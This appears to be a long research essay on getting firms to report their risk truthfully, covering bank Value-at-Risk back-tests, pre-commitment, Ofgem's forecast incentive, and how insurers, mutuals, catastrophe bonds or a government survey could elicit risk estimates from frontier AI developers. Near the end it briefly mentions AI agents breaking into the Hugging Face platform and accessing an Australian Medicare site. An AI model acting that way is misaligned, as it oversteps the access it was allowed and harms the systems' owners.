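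Regulators therefore back-test the reported VaR by counting exceptions, which are days when a bank lost more than that amount. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes the capital requirement as the bank's ten-day VaR times a multiplier. The multiplier is 3 for a bank with up to four exceptions in the past year (the "green zone") and rises in steps to 4 for a bank with ten or more. In the terms of an announcement contract, the VaR is the announcement, an exception is an incident, and the higher multiplier acts as the penalty premium.

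The table gives a rough idea of how well this works, assuming 250 independent trading days and normally distributed results. It shows capital as a multiple of the bank's true ten-day VaR.

| Share of true VaR that the bank reports | Chance of five or more exceptions in a year | Capital at a multiplier of 3 | Capital at a multiplier of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 48% | 2.7 | 3.6 |
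| 80% | 90% | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 99.7% | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Daily results make this a much better test than annual incidents do. A bank whose losses exceed its VaR four times as often as it announced has a 97% chance of leaving the green zone within a year. The ten-year test had only a 62% chance of catching a developer that had understated its risk by the same factor.

A bank that reports 70% of its true VaR will almost certainly fail the test, but even at the highest multiplier it holds less capital than an honest bank that passes. The multiplier alone can't deter a lie that large, so regulators have to rely on their other powers. Begley and colleagues note that banks outside the green zone face closer scrutiny and extra compliance costs.

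The back-test also does not quite measure the right thing, because VaR concerns ordinary bad days, while regulators worry about much larger losses over longer periods. Parkinson (1998), then an associate director at the Federal Reserve Board, pointed out in *Commentary* that a bank could pass its back-test and still suffer severe losses from more extreme price movements. Using minor AI incidents to test catastrophe risk has the same weakness.

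### Letting a bank name its own limit

The Federal Reserve Board's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) put forward an alternative that two Fed economists, Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, had developed and called pre-commitment. A bank states the most it will lose from trading over the next three or six months and holds that much capital. If it loses more, it pays a penalty. At the end of the period it can choose a new amount.

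The model by Kupiec and O'Brien (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach*, uses a fine proportional to the excess loss:

fine = ρ × max(L − K, 0)

where L is the trading loss, K is the amount the bank committed, and ρ is the fine per dollar. They compare the fine to a put option, a contract that pays its holder when an asset falls below a set value. The bank in effect gives the regulator such an option on its trading portfolio and chooses the value at which it starts to pay.

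A simplified calculation shows why the bank's choice would reveal its risk. Suppose each dollar of capital costs the bank c for the period. An extra dollar of commitment costs c for certain, and it saves ρ whenever the loss turns out to be larger than K. The bank therefore raises K until

Pr(L > K) = c/ρ

If capital costs 2% per quarter and the regulator wants a 1% chance of a breach, the fine should be $2 for each dollar of excess loss. A bank whose quarterly results average zero, with a standard deviation of $100m, then commits $233m, and the regulator never has to see the bank's model.

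But the regulator does have to know c. A bank that pays four cents for its capital would accept a 2% chance of a breach and commit only $205m against the same risk. Insolvency has a similar effect because, as Kupiec and O'Brien note, the regulator cannot collect from a bank that has failed. A bank that would be insolvent in half of its breaches would also choose a 2% chance. The commitment therefore falls when a bank is short of capital or close to failure, which is when a regulator most needs it to be accurate.

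### A pilot in which nobody lost money

The New York Clearing House, an association of large banks, organised a trial that ran for four quarters, from October 1996 to September 1997. According to the banks' own report, *Pilot Exercise* (Considine, 1998), ten banks took part, including Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Swiss Bank Corporation. Before each quarter, every bank told its regulator how much capital it was committing, and afterwards it reported its trading profit or loss. The Clearing House then circulated each bank's ratio of profit to commitment, with numbers in place of names.

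No bank breached its commitment, and the banks concluded that pre-commitment was a viable replacement for the existing rules. Parkinson was unconvinced. None of the ten banks lost money in any of the four quarters, so they would have passed even if they had committed nothing.

The pilot was too short to establish much. If each bank had a 1% chance of a breach each quarter, and breaches were independent, there was a 67% chance of seeing none in forty bank-quarters. If the chance of a breach was 5%, there was still a 13% chance of seeing none.

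The definition of profit also made a breach unlikely, because it included brokerage fees, dealers' spreads and interest as well as gains and losses on the bank's positions. Bank 9 earned between 5.1 and 6.6 times its commitment every quarter, so its results would have had to fall by more than six times the commitment before it exceeded its limit. Bank 4 earned between 0.44 and 0.84 times its commitment. Considine describes Bank 9's ratios as generally five times Bank 4's, though by the same report's figures they were seven to twelve times as high.

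The banks attributed these differences to their different businesses and attitudes to risk. That is plausible, but some may have committed too little. The banks did not share their underlying data with each other, so only the regulators could have checked.

Most of the commitments were well below the capital the banks expected the Basel rule to require. The banks took this as evidence that a multiplier of 3 was too high. They may have been right, but the pilot is poor evidence for it, because a bank that expects no real penalty has little reason to commit more.

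### The dispute over penalties

The banks ran the pilot assuming that the only penalty for a breach would be having to disclose it. The Fed had suggested fines, which it thought would be especially effective because they were transparent, and said banks could pay them into the deposit-insurance fund. It also listed higher capital requirements and limits on trading as possible penalties.

The Fed saw some value in disclosure, since news of a breach could hurt a bank's share price and raise its borrowing costs. But it asked whether the reaction might destabilise the bank. Disclosure is also harder to calibrate than a fine, because a regulator can set ρ at $2 but can't control how investors respond to bad news.

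It was also unclear when a regulator should waive the penalty. The Fed wanted to be able to suspend penalties during extreme price movements that reflected instability in the whole economy, so that banks could keep trading. It did not want to suspend a penalty merely because it would be very costly for a single bank. But a general crisis is also when many banks want to understate their risk.

Daripa and Varotto (1998), in *Value at Risk and Precommitment*, also objected that shareholders pay the fine, but managers choose the risk and usually can't be made to pay for losses. Shareholders could write contracts that controlled managers who cared only about money. But some managers also want to become stars, and controlling them tightly would reduce the bank's profits, so shareholders would tolerate some very risky trading.

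As a remedy, Daripa and Varotto proposed restricting a bank's freedom instead of fining it. A bank that breached its commitment would return to fixed capital rules for a set number of periods, then get another chance to choose its own limit. A manager who enjoys taking risks would have to weigh taking them now against having less freedom later. This resembles Rubinstein and Yaari's temporary penalty, and it works only if the manager expects to stay at the bank.

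Parkinson liked this idea and proposed a compromise in which banks could commit less than three times their VaR, subject to a floor, but would face a multiplier above 3 for an extended period after a breach. He rejected Shuji Kobayakawa's separate proposal for a menu of capital requirements and penalties, because the regulator would need to know each bank's cost of capital and investment opportunities to design it. The Fed's own economists had conceded that pre-commitment had the same problem, since the right penalty differed from bank to bank and depended on things the regulator could not measure.

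By October 1998 the Basel Committee was not actively considering pre-commitment. According to Parkinson, most regulators expected the internal-models rule to work well, and some openly doubted that pre-commitment was viable. The internal-models rule stayed in place, and its record over the following years gives some idea of how honest the banks' announcements were.

### Did banks understate their risk?

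Begley and colleagues collected VaR reports from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Europe and Canada for 2002 to 2013, a total of 497 bank-quarters. Accurate reports should have produced about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The actual average was close, at 0.54, but it combined very different periods.

| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
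| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

Poor models could explain much of the rise, because prices moved far more during the financial crisis than the models predicted. To separate the effect of poor models from understatement, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. Riskier trading should not have this effect, since a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR.

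The unluckiest banks might also have had the worst models. To check this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just on either side of the line between the green zone and the next one. A bank that has crossed the line has already paid many of the compliance costs, so it has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks just past the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just short of it.

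The comparison assumes that the quality of a bank's model does not change suddenly at the threshold. Exceptions tend to cluster, so a bank that has just had five may still be using an outdated model, but this does not easily explain a fivefold difference. On balance, the study is good evidence that banks understated their risk to save capital, although it cannot show that anyone knowingly reported a false number.

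A bank may be able to understate its risk without falsifying anything. It chooses, for example, which past data to use when it estimates how much prices will move. Several choices may be defensible, so a regulator would find it very hard to prove that one was dishonest. Begley and colleagues found that reported VaR responded less to past market volatility when a bank had little equity.

Loans give a cleaner comparison because several banks often lend to the same company. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied large American loans of this kind, for which each bank had to report its own estimate of the borrower's chance of default. Banks with less capital reported lower estimates for the same borrower at the same time, so differences in which borrowers the banks chose can't explain the result.

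An earlier version, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), measures the effect across 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. The difference between a low-capital and a high-capital bank was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by about a third. A loan's capital requirement depends on this value. The gap was larger for riskier borrowers, bigger loans and private companies, about which outsiders know less.

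The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, so it can't be explained by low-capital banks always being less cautious. They also found that low-capital banks' default estimates explained less of the variation in the interest rates on their loans. This could happen if the banks reported one estimate to their regulator and used another to set rates, or if their estimates were simply poor. The main comparison is between different banks' estimates, so it can't show how far all of them were from the true risk.

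Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used loan-level data from Germany, where banks moved to model-based capital rules at different times. They found that banks systematically under-reported risk, and that banks with more to gain under-reported it more. An earlier version of the paper found that banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates.

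Selection is a bigger concern here, because a bank may have had reasons to apply its model to some loans before others. Plosser and Santos say they compare loans by the same bank to the same company, one under the model-based rule and one under the old fixed rule. This rules out differences between borrowers but not every difference between their loans. Banks reported lower default probabilities for the loans under the model-based rule, but those loans defaulted more often. The earlier version of the paper also found that banks charged higher interest rates on loans under the model-based rule, which suggests that they had noticed the extra risk. Of the evidence in these studies, this comes closest to showing that banks knew more than they reported.

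Plosser and Santos point out that the rules for loans specified no penalty for a model that performed badly. The rules for trading did, but banks still under-reported risk when they were short of capital. A test and a penalty are therefore not enough if the penalty is small and comes after the bank has got through the difficult period.

### Weitzman's bonus for an accurate target

Utilities are usually tempted to do the opposite and overstate their costs. A network company that expects to spend £100m gains by forecasting £120m, because the regulator may then let it charge customers more. A planner who asks a factory manager for a production target has a similar problem, because the manager wants an easy one.

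Martin Weitzman analysed a solution in 1976, in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*. The planner suggests a target T, the manager announces a target a, and the factory then produces y. Leaving out a fixed sum, the manager's bonus is

β(a − T) + α(y − a) if y is at least a

β(a − T) − γ(a − y) if y is less than a

with α < β < γ. The manager earns β for each unit promised, but only α for each unit beyond the promise, and loses γ for each unit short of it.

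Suppose the three rates are £1, £2 and £3, the suggested target is 90, and the manager knows that the factory will produce 100. Announcing 100 earns £20. Announcing 90 earns only £10 for beating the target, and announcing 110 earns £40 minus a £30 penalty, which is also £10. The manager earns most by announcing the true figure because each unit produced above the target earns £2 if it was announced and only £1 if it wasn't, while each unit announced but not produced earns £2 and then incurs a £3 penalty.

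If output is uncertain, a risk-neutral manager raises the announcement until the gain from one more promised unit equals its expected cost:

Pr(y < a) = (β − α)/(γ − α)

With these rates the answer is one half, so the manager announces the median. The planner can get a more cautious target by raising γ. A pre-commitment works much the same way, except that the bank states a loss it will rarely exceed.

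If this year's announcement can raise next year's suggested target, the ratchet effect returns.

### Ofgem's Information Quality Incentive

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, used a scheme based on the same principle to set what network companies could charge. It called the scheme the Information Quality Incentive, or IQI. The Competition and Markets Authority, or CMA, explained how it worked when it heard an appeal in 2015. Ofgem compared a company's forecast of its spending with its own estimate of what an efficient company would need. The comparison determined three things:

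- The allowance, which gave Ofgem's estimate a weight of 75% and the company's forecast a weight of 25%.
- The sharing rate, the part of any underspend that the company kept and of any overspend that it had to bear. A higher forecast led to a lower rate.
- Additional income, an upfront reward or penalty that fell as the forecast rose.

If Ofgem's estimate is 100, the company forecasts F and it then spends C, its total reward is

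s(F) × (75 + 0.25F − C) + I(F)

where s is the sharing rate and I is the additional income. Ofgem published the results in matrices. The following table works through the row for a company that spends 110, from the matrix for transmission networks reproduced in Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018). All amounts are in £m for each £100m of Ofgem's estimate.

| Forecast | Allowance | Sharing rate | Company's share of the overspend | Additional income | Total |
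|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | 50% | −5.00 | +2.50 | −2.50 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 47.5% | −3.56 | +1.19 | −2.38 |
| 120 | 105.0 | 45% | −2.25 | −0.25 | −2.50 |
| 130 | 107.5 | 42.5% | −1.06 | −1.81 | −2.88 |
| 140 | 110.0 | 40% | 0.00 | −3.50 | −3.50 |

The company loses money whatever it forecast, because it spent more than Ofgem thought necessary, but it loses least if it forecast 110. A high forecast increases the allowance but reduces the additional income by more than the company gains from the larger allowance.

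In this matrix, the sharing rate falls by a quarter of a percentage point for each point the forecast rises, and Ofgem set the additional income to match. The total then equals the reward for a correct forecast minus 0.00125 × (F − C)². This is the quadratic scoring rule again, so a risk-neutral company that is unsure of its costs does best by forecasting their average.

It also means that lying cost companies little. Forecasting ten points too high cost a company £0.125m for every £100m of Ofgem's estimate. The charge was doubled to £0.25m in the matrix for electricity distribution, the local networks that supply homes and businesses. Ofgem gave a similar example from gas distribution, where a company that forecast £105m and spent £85m was only £0.3m worse off than if it had forecast correctly.

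The matrix's small penalty for a false forecast makes honesty the best policy only if the company cannot influence Ofgem's own estimate, because a higher estimate is very valuable to the company. In the transmission matrix, a company that expects to spend £100m but forecasts £110m gains overall if the exaggeration raises Ofgem's estimate by more than about £0.24m. In electricity distribution, the threshold is about £0.40m.

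Ofgem based its estimates for electricity distribution partly on comparisons between the 14 companies. It used the upper quartile, the level of the more efficient companies, so the effect of any one forecast is harder to calculate than with a simple average. If one of 14 equal-sized companies exaggerated its forecast by £10m, a simple average would rise by about £0.71m, more than enough to make the exaggeration profitable. Ofgem listed companies' influence on the estimate among the points to consider in a revised IQI.

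### A change after the forecasts were in

The appeal concerned a change that Ofgem made after the companies had submitted their plans. In March 2013 Ofgem had said that a company would earn its cost of capital but no extra reward if it forecast the same spending as Ofgem's estimate and then spent that amount. When the plans came in, Ofgem found that none of the companies would qualify for a reward. It moved the break-even point from 100% of its estimate to 102.9%, saying that it wanted to reward companies whose information had helped its comparisons.

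British Gas, which pays the networks' charges, objected. The change could not have improved forecasts that Ofgem already had. Ofgem had also argued in 2013 that relaxing the matrix would increase rewards for everyone "without changing the incentives". The CMA partly upheld the complaint and cut the companies' revenue by about £105m, or less than 0.4%, over the whole price-control period, according to Oxera's *Electricity distribution*. Ofgem was generous after the fact and customers would have paid for it, whereas most of the theory of commitment deals with a principal that exploits an honest announcement.

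The five company groups in the final results had forecast between 4% and 13% more than Ofgem's estimate. UK Power Networks was the highest, at 13.4%. If it had expected to spend only the roughly £5.8bn that Ofgem estimated, the false forecast would have cost it about £26m. However, a forecast above a regulator's estimate may be honest.

### Why Ofgem dropped the scheme

By 2018, the price controls in three of the four sectors were more than halfway through. Ofgem found that companies had systematically forecast higher spending than they now expected by the end of the controls. The reported gaps ranged from 1% to 23% across different groups of companies.

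Ofgem cautioned that some of the difference could reflect greater efficiency and better service, which the IQI could not distinguish from inflated forecasts. A company that expects to spend £100m and then finds a way to spend £90m has the same record as one that expected to spend £90m but reported £100m. Input prices may also have risen more slowly than everyone expected. Still, a company that responds to the IQI's incentives should include the savings it expects to find in its forecast, so gaps in the same direction across so many companies are at least a reason for suspicion.

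Ofgem presented three options for the next price controls. One was a stronger IQI, under which the company that forecast £105m and spent £85m would lose £2m instead of £0.3m. But a company that disagreed modestly with Ofgem's estimate could face a severe upfront penalty.

The second option, from the water regulator Ofwat, gave companies better sharing rates for lower forecasts but no additional income. This does not reward accuracy. The lowest forecast is always at least as good for the company as any other, unless the regulator uses it to set a lower allowance. In Ofwat's matrix, a company that spends 90 earns 6.5 if it forecast 80 and 6 if it forecast 90, while a company that spends 110 loses 5 for any forecast of 100 or less.

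The third option tied the sharing rate to how well Ofgem could independently estimate a company's costs. If Ofgem can estimate £600m of a company's £1bn of costs this way, it applies a 50% rate to that £600m and zero to the rest, so the overall rate is 30%. A company therefore keeps less of its savings when Ofgem relies heavily on the company's own figures.

For the price controls that began in 2021, Ofgem replaced the IQI with a version of this third approach. It also introduced a Business Plan Incentive, which rewards or penalises companies for the quality of their plans and for how their costs compare with Ofgem's own estimates, and it kept a Business Plan Incentive in the next round, RIIO-3. Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations* reports that six of eight companies received rewards, and that the results ranged from −0.118 to +0.118 percentage points of return on equity. Ofgem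 allowed 85% of the spending companies requested, compared with 84% in the previous round. Companies and regulator were therefore still about as far apart as before, though this does not mean that the 15% Ofgem disallowed was requested dishonestly.

### What carries over to AI developers

Regulators can check reports from banks and network companies much more easily than reports from AI developers. A trading desk records a profit or loss about 250 times a year, and accountants can check what a network company spent. Both kinds of firm also expect to deal with the same regulators for decades, and a network company can't move its cables abroad. A frontier AI developer has few serious incidents and keeps many of the records itself, so lessons from these industries apply only by analogy. If regulators struggled to get truthful reports under these conditions, they will probably find it harder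 with AI developers.

Firms under-report risk when they are short of money, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI developers. An insurer should therefore be most suspicious when a developer that badly needs to raise funds reports low risk. It should also expect several developers to understate their risk at once if investment becomes scarce across the industry.

The loan studies suggest a check that works even if no incidents have occurred. A principal could collect risk estimates for the same model from several parties, such as its developer, an outside evaluator and a cloud company that sells access to it. An unusually low estimate from the developer would be a reason to investigate. As with the banks, though, agreement would not prove the estimates right, particularly if all the parties earned money from the model.

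Ofgem's experience shows the danger of using developers' announcements to set the benchmark they are judged against. In a simple average of 14 companies, each company moves the average by 7% of its exaggeration. With five developers, each would move it by 20%. The principal could remove a developer's influence over its own benchmark by comparing it with the average of the others, but all five would still benefit if they understated their risk together.

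An AI regulator would also have a worse fallback. When Ofgem stopped trusting the IQI to produce honest forecasts, it could rely more on its own estimates because it had years of cost data from similar companies. An AI regulator that stopped relying on developers' announcements would have no comparable record of incidents.

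## Fitting such a contract to frontier AI developers

Insurers sell AI developers little cover, partly because they have no long record of AI incidents. An announcement contract needs a principal, which could be a private insurer, a mutual owned by the developers, investors in catastrophe bonds, or a government fund. The case for each rests on a proposal or an inference.

### The market in late 2026

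Anthropic filed its share prospectus on 26 October 2026. In it, the company warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also warned that it may be unable to get some kinds of AI insurance on reasonable terms, or at all (IT Masters Mag, *IPO de Anthropic*). The prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's losses without limit, and a $1.5bn copyright settlement that insurance did not fully pay (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay such claims themselves (Tufts Now, 2026, *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims*).

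Existing specialist policies are small. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models is limited to $50m, half the cost of one incident in the running example. It also cites the head of Testudo, a specialist AI insurer, as saying that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

Most of the AI risk that insurers carry is in ordinary business policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers have begun to add exclusions. One standard form removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 American states, though Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes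 their use so far as limited. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that the one truly new problem for insurers is that their customers depend on the same few models. Their comparison covers insurers' public statements, which may differ from the terms of the contracts.

The latest AI insurance products are for businesses that use AI, and developers are in a worse position. In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized American companies that use AI agents, on sale from 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*). *When AI Goes Rogue*, a December 2026 analysis by the law firm Stewarts, considers the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging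 Face. In such a case the victim's cyber policy might well pay, but the developer's own cyber policy would not automatically cover the developer's liability. The developer's policy for professional errors would generally pay only if the company itself had committed a wrongful act.

A $50m policy offers little protection to a company with more than $100bn in cash, but an announcement contract is meant to get information. The cover can be small if the bond and the difference in premiums are large enough to influence what the developer announces. A private insurer could therefore be the principal for ordinary incidents. Its main weakness is that a developer with a bad record can move to a rival insurer.

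### A mutual owned by developers

Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers insure each other against catastrophes through a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. It would be modelled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual for American nuclear operators. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout prefers a legal mandate that leads to a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. This insurer would cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude.

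This is close to the market that Dionne and Lasserre's theorem assumes, in which customers can't buy cover elsewhere. Trout would also bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they insure. An announcement contract with a captive would be worthless, because the developer would pay any penalty to its own subsidiary.

The members of a mutual understand the technology and pay for each other's incidents, so they have the ability and the motive to catch a lie. Ownership does not weaken the penalty, because with five equal owners, the liar gets back a fifth of any penalty but also bears a fifth of the premium the mutual loses through the lie, so the two effects cancel.

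The danger is that all five members understate their risk and regulators relax the rules as a result. Every member would benefit, so none would have a reason to complain. A member's announcement could also reveal trade secrets to competitors, so independent staff would have to keep the records and pass only totals to the members.

### Investors in catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes a catastrophe bond for AI, which would transfer risk to investors. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly coupon. If a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it.

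The coupon equals the expected annual loss plus a multiple of that loss to reward investors for taking the risk. The proposal assumes an expected annual loss of 2% of the money invested and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10m a year, their bonds would provide $350m to $500m of cover. Each developer would also pay a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, which would independently rate its safety practices. Nobody has built this index yet.

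The trigger for payment is hard to choose. A court award identifies the responsible party fairly accurately, but may take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment but may not match the actual harm. Using total losses across the industry avoids arguments about blame, but makes careful developers share the cost of losses caused by careless ones.

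A developer would find it hard to renegotiate with a large number of bondholders, which is an advantage of having them as principals. Their money is also in place before any harm occurs. But that money only guarantees the payout and doesn't ensure that the developer is honest, so the developer would still have to post its own bond.

The market price wouldn't reveal the risk very precisely. A 12% coupon is consistent with an expected loss of 4% and a multiple of 2, or with 1.7% and a multiple of 6. Trout and colleagues also point out that investors know much less than developers do, so someone would still have to pay for an expensive assessment. The developer could report its own estimate of the probability that the bond will be triggered, but triggers would be too rare to test that estimate.

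Trout and colleagues would use several of these principals together. Their July 2026 proposal for an AI "insurance stack" has eight components: shared incident data, catastrophe models, safety standards, clearer contracts, evaluation of customers, pricing, monitoring and claims handling. They believe that insurers could provide cover in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they cooperate. For the largest losses, private funds would cover the first portion and the government would cover the excess. American nuclear insurance already works this way. Insurers pay about $500m, then the industry collectively pays about $13bn, and then the government pays.

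According to its summary, the proposal bases pricing on evaluation scores and usage data, and none of its eight components involves a developer announcing a probability. But the shared database and the detailed investigations after incidents would supply outcomes that an announcement contract could count.

### A government indemnity programme

Trout's 2024 proposal makes the government the principal. It is called the AI Disaster Insurance Program and would work as follows:

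1. Each year, the government surveys experts about the chance of various disasters. The respondents include developers, independent researchers and possibly insurers and public agencies. A typical question would ask how likely a particular disaster is, within a given period, for a model trained with a given amount of computing.
2. An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security estimates how much harm each disaster would do. The government combines these figures with the survey to set a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey.
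3. A developer pays the fee for every training run above a threshold of effective compute, which is the number of operations adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It cannot train a new frontier model unless it took part in the last survey.
4. The government uses the fees to help pay for safety research that developers choose.

For the last step, Trout suggests quadratic financing, in which a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each give $1m, the government adds $12m and the project gets $16m. If one developer gives $4m, the government adds nothing. The formula therefore favours research that several developers find useful.

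The sample question asks about models of a given size, not about a particular company. If the fee depended only on those answers, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for a training run of the same size. Trout criticises the old nuclear fees for much the same reason. The survey would therefore have to ask about each developer by name, which would increase the developers' conflict of interest.

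### Scoring answers against other answers

The programme pays respondents by the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for someone who gives answer k is

score = ln(f_k / g_k) + α × Σ f_j · ln(q_j / f_j)

where f_j is the share of respondents who gave answer j, g_j is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, q_j is the respondent's own prediction, and α is a positive weight. The sum runs over all the possible answers. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

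Suppose the government asks many experts whether a certain developer is risky. If it is, 60% of them have seen warning signs, and if it is safe, 20% have. The experts begin with even odds. One who has seen a warning sign puts a 75% chance on "risky" and predicts that half the others will say yes. One who has not puts a 33% chance on it and predicts that a third will say yes. If everyone else is honest, the first term of the score averages:

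| Expert | If it answers yes | If it answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen a warning sign | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| Has not seen one | −0.28 | +0.05 |

Both do better by telling the truth. An expert who has seen a warning sign has reason to think such signs are more common than the others expect, so a truthful "yes" is likely to be surprisingly common.

Suppose a developer in the survey has seen a warning sign but would save $15m a year by answering no. The lie lowers its score by about 0.30 points, so each point must be worth at least $49m to keep it honest. Trout's first remedy, a dramatically larger reward, would mean stakes of this size. When α is 1, the scores add up to zero, so the respondents in effect pay each other. An honest expert who had seen no warning sign would then lose $24m if the developer turned out to be risky, so the government would have to restrict such stakes to developers.

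The stakes can be much smaller if the fee depends on the average of 100 answers. One answer then changes the developer's fee by $0.15m, and stakes of $0.5m a point are enough. But the developer's knowledge then counts for only 1% of the estimate. The second remedy, which sets each developer's fee without using that developer's answer, reduces that weight to zero.

Trout would also make sure that most respondents are independent experts, so that each can expect most of the others to be honest. If everyone agreed to say no and to predict that everyone would, each would score zero. With α at 1, that is also the average score when everyone is honest, so the group would lose nothing by lying. The proposal includes heavy fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers, and a ban on developers running their own surveys of experts beforehand.

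A more fundamental difference from an announcement contract is that the survey compares answers only with each other, so no later event corrects them. If every expert makes the same mistake, they can all score well. But not relying on later events is also the method's main advantage, because the government can collect a fee for extinction risk without waiting for evidence that would arrive too late.

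The survey is also poor at extracting what only the developer knows. Suppose the developer's own tests reveal a new kind of danger, but it learns nothing from them about what outsiders have seen. It still thinks it equally likely that 60% or 20% of the experts have seen warning signs. An honest yes now scores −0.12 on average and a false no scores −0.05, so the developer does slightly better by lying. Trout argues that the survey would make better use of private information than the alternatives. That seems right for information scattered among many experts, but an announcement contract is better suited to information held by one company, provided the danger shows up in incidents that the principal can count.

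### Can insurers price a developer's own risk?

A private principal would also have to set a premium for each announcement. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect insurers to price AI risk by crude measures such as a company's size and industry, so that spending on safety would not lower a developer's premium. They base this on cyber insurance. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber market grow, hoping that insurers would spread good security practices. The market grew, but insurers relied mainly on questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers set prices by revenue and sector, and a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise.

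*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies the same weakness. Insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the safety controls they claim.

Weil (2026) is more optimistic in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Insurers have a reason to price accurately, because they lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. They covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses. They could base AI premiums on a model's evaluations, training compute and uses, and charge more where evidence is limited, which would give developers a reason to make their risk easier to assess. Trout and colleagues add that records of past losses would always lag behind the technology.

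The two sides disagree less about catastrophes. Weil accepts that an insurer has little reason to price a loss that would bankrupt it, and would rely on other tools for such losses, including shared liability among developers and public backstops. The two sides mainly disagree about whether an insurer will spend enough to properly assess the losses it could pay.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about AI insurance will prove exaggerated, because cyber insurance also began small and is now a $16.6bn business in the United States. But this doesn't answer Schwarcz and Wolff's objection that the cyber market grew without making customers much safer.

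Their evidence is strong for ordinary businesses that use AI, but weaker for the few companies that build frontier models. A thorough $1m technical review makes no sense for a customer that pays $20,000 a year, but it would take 5% of the premium for a developer that pays $20m. Competition could still discourage these reviews, since an insurer that skips them can charge less. A single mutual insurer would not have that problem. However, the optimists' case rests on evidence from other industries, and insurers have yet to show that they can price a frontier developer's risk.

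An announcement contract would make the insurer's task easier, because the developer provides the estimate and the insurer only has to check it against incidents. But the contract would still face a second problem that Schwarcz and Wolff raise: companies hide failures when they can, and cyber insurers may avoid collecting detailed reports because people suing their customers could obtain them. Executives also have personal reasons to stay silent. Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could in some cases use an internally reported safety problem to deny executives their liability cover. He meant this as a way to strengthen safety commitments, but it could also make executives reluctant to put a high risk estimate in writing.

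### Reports that the law already requires

A contract could use some of the reports that developers must already make. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, and summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risk from using models internally. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

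These reports could supply both an announcement and some outcomes, but neither would fit the contract well. A developer can describe its risk in words instead of giving a number. Most of the incidents it must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so they are too rare to test the announcement. OpenAI's access to the Australian Medicare site would probably not have qualified as a reportable incident.

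SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Like a contract that excuses honest mistakes, this exception favours developers that don't investigate their risk. The law caps fines at only $1m (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*), compared with the $322m needed in the ten-year example.

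New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it occurred. The shorter deadline is better for a contract because late reports weaken the test.

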